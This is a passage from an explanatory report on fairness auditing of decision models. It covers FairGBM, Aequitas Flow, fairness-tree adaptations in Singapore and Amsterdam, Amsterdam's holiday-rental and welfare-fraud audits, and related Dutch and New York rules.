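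Bachmat and Livni Navon propose comparing each group's correct selections with the number the programme could have reached by giving that group every place. In the first example, that number is 1,000 for group A and 100 for group B. Making the two groups' shares of these maximums equal would give each group 500 places and reach about 550 people. This limits the loss but leaves group B, which has poorer data, with much lower recall. Better data on group B would address the cause.

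Separate cut-offs may also be illegal. Singh, Kalita and Singh (2026), in *Operationalizing Fairness*, argue that American law forbids them in hiring and lending, citing the Civil Rights Act of 1991 and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. They are computer scientists, and the law outside hiring and lending is less settled. *Case Study* reports that legal scholars disagree about *Ricci v. DeStefano*, a Supreme Court employment case. Some think its reasoning might prohibit adjusting a model's results by race. Others reply that the harm in *Ricci* came from withdrawing a benefit already awarded, which adjusting future decisions does not do.

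Singh and colleagues instead use one cut-off for everyone. Users give weights to missed cases, false alarms and differences in recall, and the software finds the cut-off with the lowest weighted total. If that would select too many people, it raises the cut-off until the number fits the budget. The budget determined the final cut-off in more than 80% of the configurations they tested, so in those cases the weight on differences in recall had no effect. This is expected because a given model with one cut-off and a fixed number of places can produce only one list. An organisation that cannot use separate cut-offs therefore has to change the model.

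### FairGBM and Aequitas Flow

Saleiro's group at Feedzai developed a way to do that in *FairGBM* (Cruz, Belém and colleagues, 2022). The method adapts gradient-boosted trees, a popular type of model that adds small decision trees one at a time, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. After each tree, FairGBM checks the groups' error rates and increases a penalty while they remain too far apart. Error rates are hard to optimise directly because they change in jumps as people cross the cut-off, so FairGBM uses a smooth approximation to build the trees and the real error rates to set the penalties.

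The researchers tested FairGBM on American census data. The task was to predict whether people earned more than $50,000, with equal false negative rates for men and women. On a scale where 100% is exact parity, FairGBM scored 99.3% with 81.7% accuracy, while an ordinary boosted model scored 74.6% with 81.1% accuracy. FairGBM took about twice as long to train as the ordinary model, and the strongest competing method took almost 22 times as long.

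Another test of FairGBM used over 500,000 bank account applications, about 1% of them fraudulent. The bank allowed the model to block at most 5% of honest customers, and the goal was an equal false positive rate across age groups. FairGBM scored 87.5% for fairness and caught 65.9% of the fraud. The ordinary model caught 61.1% and scored 66.6% for fairness, though its fairness score varied widely between runs. One competing method came close to equal rates but caught only 23.7% of the fraud.

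FairGBM can enforce parity at a chosen cut-off, so it avoids the main weakness Lamba and colleagues found in earlier training methods. But Cruz and colleagues did not test it on the four public policy problems, and the bank's limit was on the false positive rate rather than the number of people selected.

*Aequitas Flow* (Jesus, Saleiro and colleagues, 2024) extended the original Aequitas toolkit, which could audit a finished model but could not train a fairer one. It adds 15 methods for producing fairer models, including FairGBM, and 11 data sets. It trains models with many settings, audits each one and plots fairness against performance. The plot marks the models that no other model beats on both measures and highlights the one with the best trade-off. Which model is best depends on how much weight fairness gets, so the choice still requires a policy decision.

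According to Jesus and colleagues, Fairlearn and IBM's AIF360 lack built-in tools for tuning and selecting models and for comparing methods. Unlike Aequitas Flow, both packages support models that predict a quantity, such as a person's income.

### After deployment

A model that passes an audit may fail later, as laws, policing or the population change. Saleiro called this a limit of the whole approach, since every audit covers one sample, and group sizes and base rates may differ the following month or year. He suggested auditing over a sliding window of recent data, or adding up results over time, but said the problem remained unsolved.

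In Los Angeles, the team made predictions for the second half of 2017 before it had the outcomes. Of the 150 people selected, 104 returned to the system, a precision of 69%. The team could keep checking predictions this way because the city would use a person's plan only if that person came back, so the plan could not prevent the predicted return. A job-training programme is harder to audit. If someone finds work after the training, nobody knows whether they would have found it anyway, so the programme cannot measure its recall directly. *Case Study* suggests borrowing methods from programme evaluation and causal inference here.

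More frequent audits do not help with biased labels. Suppose two groups each have 100 people in need, but the records show all 100 in the first group and only 50 in the second. The model selects 50 of the 100 recorded in the first group and 25 of the 50 in the second, so the audit measures a recall of 50% for both. If the model selects only 5 of the 50 people whose need went unrecorded, the second group's true recall is 30%. Repeated audits would still show equal recall for as long as the records missed the same people.

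## What is known about the effect on practitioners

The tutors wanted to change how people who build decision systems check them for bias. No known study measures whether the tutorials did so, for example by comparing attendees' audits with those of similar people who did not attend. The available evidence is indirect and consists of usage figures for Aequitas, guides from Singapore and Amsterdam that reuse the fairness tree, and a few accounts of how public bodies audit their models.

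### Usage figures

Aequitas is free, and anyone can use it without having heard of the tutorials. Its GitHub page had 632 stars and 107 forks, according to an undated listing kept by Data Science for Social Good, a training programme now at Carnegie Mellon. A star is roughly a bookmark, and a fork is a copy of the code that the user can change. Aequitas had more than three times as many stars as Triage, the group's toolkit for building risk models, but fewer than the group's general guide to data science for social good, which had 981. The listing also includes materials for two Carnegie Mellon courses on applied machine learning, one of them on public policy, which give the group another way to reach future practitioners.

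Early figures for the Aequitas web page show over 2,400 sessions from 1,300 users, an average of fewer than two each. These numbers are evidence of interest but of little more, since someone may star a repository and never install it, or upload a file once out of curiosity. The figures also exclude any team that learned the fairness tree at KDD and then calculated its disparities in a spreadsheet.

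### Singapore's version of the tree

AI Verify is a toolkit from Singapore for testing AI systems. In its user guide, the AI Verify Foundation explains that it adapted the Aequitas tree to make it easier to understand. Its version has three questions:

- Does fairness in this case concern equal representation, wrong predictions or correct predictions?
- Which people matter most, for example qualified people who miss an opportunity or unqualified people who get one?
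- Does the final decision depend heavily on the model?

The last answer determines whether the measure starts from the model's predictions or from the true outcomes. In the guide's example, an employer predicts which applicants will get a job. The employer cares most about offering jobs to qualified people and leaves the final decision to a human, so the tree leads to equal recall.

This version has no question about whether the intervention is punitive or assistive. The word "opportunity" implies that people want to be selected, which suits hiring but not tax audits or jail. Someone auditing a bail model would have to treat detention as an opportunity and innocent defendants as unqualified for it. The foundation also dropped the questions about trust in the labels and about programmes that can reach only a few of the people in need.

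The new branch for correct predictions adds fewer new tests than it appears to, because AI Verify defines most of its measures as differences between groups, whereas Aequitas uses ratios. If recall is 70% for men and 60% for women, their false negative rates are 30% and 40%, and both measures show a gap of ten percentage points. The same is true of precision and the false discovery rate (FDR), and of the false omission rate and its complement. The nine measures in the guide are therefore only six different tests. Differences can also hide a serious problem in a small programme. In Los Angeles, the highest recall for any group was 0.81%, so a group from which the model selected nobody would have trailed that group by less than one percentage point.

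The third question is harder to defend, because how much an organisation relies on a model doesn't obviously affect which people it should compare. In the textbook's second jail example, a court that relied heavily on the model would compare prisoners and miss the disparity that a less reliant court would find among innocent people. The guide also swaps the definitions of the false positive rate (FPR) and the false negative rate, so a reader who picks a measure by its definition could pick the wrong one.

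### Amsterdam's Fairness Handbook

The City of Amsterdam's *Fairness Handbook* (2022), by Selma Muhammad, stays much closer to the original Aequitas fairness tree. The handbook, a manual for people who build or commission the city's models, reproduces the tree and explains each branch. Muhammad acknowledges that the tree inspired much of the chapter on bias analysis.

Muhammad cites the 2020 KDD abstract in the handbook, but for an example unrelated to the tree. A relief agency that uses social media posts to assess damage after a disaster may overlook elderly people and places with poor internet access. Muhammad credits the tree to the 2018 Aequitas paper, though the diagram seems to be a later version, since it includes the branch for programmes that reach only a small fraction of those in need. Muhammad also draws on the tutors' textbook chapter for the distinction between punitive and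 assistive interventions and for the advice to discuss possible errors with the people affected. The handbook is good evidence that the tutors' ideas spread, but much weaker evidence that the tutorial spread them, because their written work is enough to explain what Amsterdam borrowed.

Muhammad's handbook recommends setting an acceptable range for each model with its stakeholders, instead of applying the 80% rule as many auditors would. It also adds equalized odds for interventions that are punitive for some people and assistive for others. This measure requires both recall and the false positive rate to be equal across groups. It would suit child welfare, where Saleiro had told auditors to follow both the punitive and assistive branches.

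The formula printed for equalized odds is actually the formula for precision. In Saleiro's example of 20 people, a team using the printed formula would find no disparity, even though the model violates equalized odds because the groups' false positive rates differ.

In the handbook, Muhammad is also less cautious about labels than the tutors are. Muhammad writes that users can generally trust the labels in most data sets, and illustrates the question with fraud prediction. But fraud labels usually come from past investigations, and officials may have investigated some groups more often or more harshly than others.

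### The holiday-rental audit

The most detailed account of someone using the tree also comes from Amsterdam. In an undated series of posts, the city's data scientists describe how they audited a model that helps the city find illegal holiday rentals. Residents may rent their homes to tourists for at most 30 nights a year, to at most four people at a time. When a neighbour or a rental platform reports an address, the model estimates the probability of an illegal rental. An employee sees this estimate and the main reasons for it, then decides whether the case deserves a visit.

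The team wrote that the tree was "of great help" in selecting a measure. They focused on errors because an investigation is a burden on the resident. They generally trusted the labels, although they knew that investigators could miss some illegal rentals. They regarded investigations as punitive and cared most about residents who were investigated without cause. These answers led them to the false positive rate, and they adopted the usual range of 0.8 to 1.25.

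This choice is harder because, in principle, the department investigates every case eventually, so the model mainly affects which addresses come first. A false positive may bring an innocent household an earlier visit rather than an extra one. The tree does not include a question about whether people the model passes over will escape the intervention.

The results are in the last post of the series, the City of Amsterdam's *Analyzing Bias in Machine Learning*. The team inverted any group's false positive rate ratio that was above 1, then summarised the results as the average distance of the ratios from 1.

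| Cases used for the test | Average distance from parity |
|---|---|
| Most recent 20% of cases | 0.40 |
| Random mix of old and new cases | 0.16 |
| Random mix, without cases that nobody had reported | 0.31 |

The first result was so bad that the team looked for a cause. They found that the older data included cases the city had opened without a report from the public. The recent data had no such cases because the city had suspended its other ways of finding them during the pandemic. The team concluded that the city needed these other methods to reduce bias, and by then it had resumed them.

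That conclusion is reasonable, but 0.16 is less reassuring than it looks, because adding unreported cases can lower the average without making errors any more equal among residents whose neighbours do report them. The figure for reported addresses was 0.31, which suggests that the errors there were still quite unequal.

The audit also found that the model made more errors of this kind at addresses where only men lived than at addresses with at least one woman. The team removed sex from the model and confirmed that the disparity was gone. They also removed age, although its ratio of 1.11 was acceptable. They had agreed at the start to keep such features only if they were unbiased and important to the predictions. Neither feature was very important, so the team would have removed both whatever the audit found. The audit influenced their view of how the city should find cases more than it influenced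 the model.

The ratios for nationality and country of birth were all within the range. The team had to establish a legal basis for using the population register before it could check these ratios. It had no data on eleven other attributes, including religion, ethnicity and disability, and noted that its results did not show whether the model was fair by any other measure.

In this case, a team used the tree to choose a measure and could explain each step. The case does not show what they would have chosen without it. The team credited the tree to the University of Chicago and did not mention the tutorials.

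### The Smart Check model

Amsterdam also developed Smart Check, a model for deciding which welfare applications to investigate. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the city chose to compare the share of each group that was wrongly flagged, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. It rejected the FDR because it thought that measure was mostly about efficiency. The measure it chose is on the punitive branch of the fairness tree, and the handbook illustrates it with a fraud model.

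The resemblance does not show that the city used the handbook. Neither Lighthouse Reports nor *Researchworthiness*, Smart Check's official entry in the Algorithm Register, mentions it. The entry lists a framework from the Court of Auditors and several impact assessments, including one on human rights. The city also began designing the model in 2019, about three years before the handbook came out. The same measure could easily have come from the city's own discussion of who is harmed by an error, so Smart Check's results are not evidence about the tree.

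### Measures and the law

Weerts (2026), in *Algoritmes en Discriminatie*, studied fairness methods for the Dutch human rights institute, using published research and interviews with 14 data professionals in public and semi-public organisations. Weerts names the Amsterdam handbook among several Dutch frameworks for identifying and preventing bias, but writes that lawyers and data scientists are often still unsure where quantitative methods overlap with the legal test for discrimination and where they differ. A sample of 14 could reveal problems that practitioners face, but not how common they are.

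Under Dutch law, a rule that seems neutral can be indirect discrimination if it particularly disadvantages a protected group. Such a rule is lawful if it has a legitimate aim, if it is a suitable and proportionate way to achieve that aim, and if no less intrusive way would work. A ratio between 0.8 and 1.25 does not show whether a rule meets any of these conditions. A ratio outside the range does not prove discrimination, because the organisation may be able to justify the difference. The holiday-rental team did not make this distinction when they wrote that a ratio above 1.25 meant that one group "is being discriminated against".

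Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers to have a bias audit before they use AI to screen candidates. Rules the city adopted that year specify the measure the auditor must use, the impact ratio. For a tool that selects candidates, this is each group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group selected most often. It corresponds to proportional selection in the fairness tree.

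A fixed measure makes audits easier to compare and stops an employer from choosing whichever measure looks best. It also works without true outcomes, which employers rarely have for people they did not hire. But a hiring tool could select equal shares of men and women while rejecting a far larger share of qualified women than of qualified men, and the required ratio would not reveal this. An employer using the tree would at least have to consider whether such errors matter.

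### When the objection is to the system itself

Audits are also criticised for reducing fairness to a number and leaving out whether the organisation should use the model at all. Weerts argues that metrics and technical fixes are never enough to detect and prevent discrimination. The risk also depends on what happens to the people selected, whether they already belong to a marginalised group, and whether they have an effective way to object. Repeated checks on one group can also stigmatise it, because officials find more violations where they look more often.

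Smart Check faced this objection before its pilot. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes the city's meetings with its Participation Council, a 15-member committee that included welfare recipients and their advocates. The council persuaded the city to use fewer variables and to exclude age. But in March 2022 it called for an end to the experiment, which it argued affected fundamental rights and was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, thought officials had used every recommended tool on "something that is fundamentally a bad idea".

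The fairness tree cannot represent this position, because its first question assumes that the organisation will select people. A welfare recipient who used it could say which errors would be worst, but not that the city should leave applicants alone.

The tutors reply that the whole system and its outcomes have to be fair, not only the model. In later work with Emily Black and others, Ghani and Rodolfa examined fairness across the whole pipeline, from how an organisation defines its problem to how it uses the predictions. Members of the Participation Council did not want a better pipeline, so this work addresses their objection less well than the complaint about narrow metrics.

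The holiday-rental audit supports the tutors on the narrower point. The team's most useful finding was that the city's way of discovering cases affected who bore the errors, which they could not have learned by adjusting the model's cut-off. They found it by investigating why a ratio was so far from 1.
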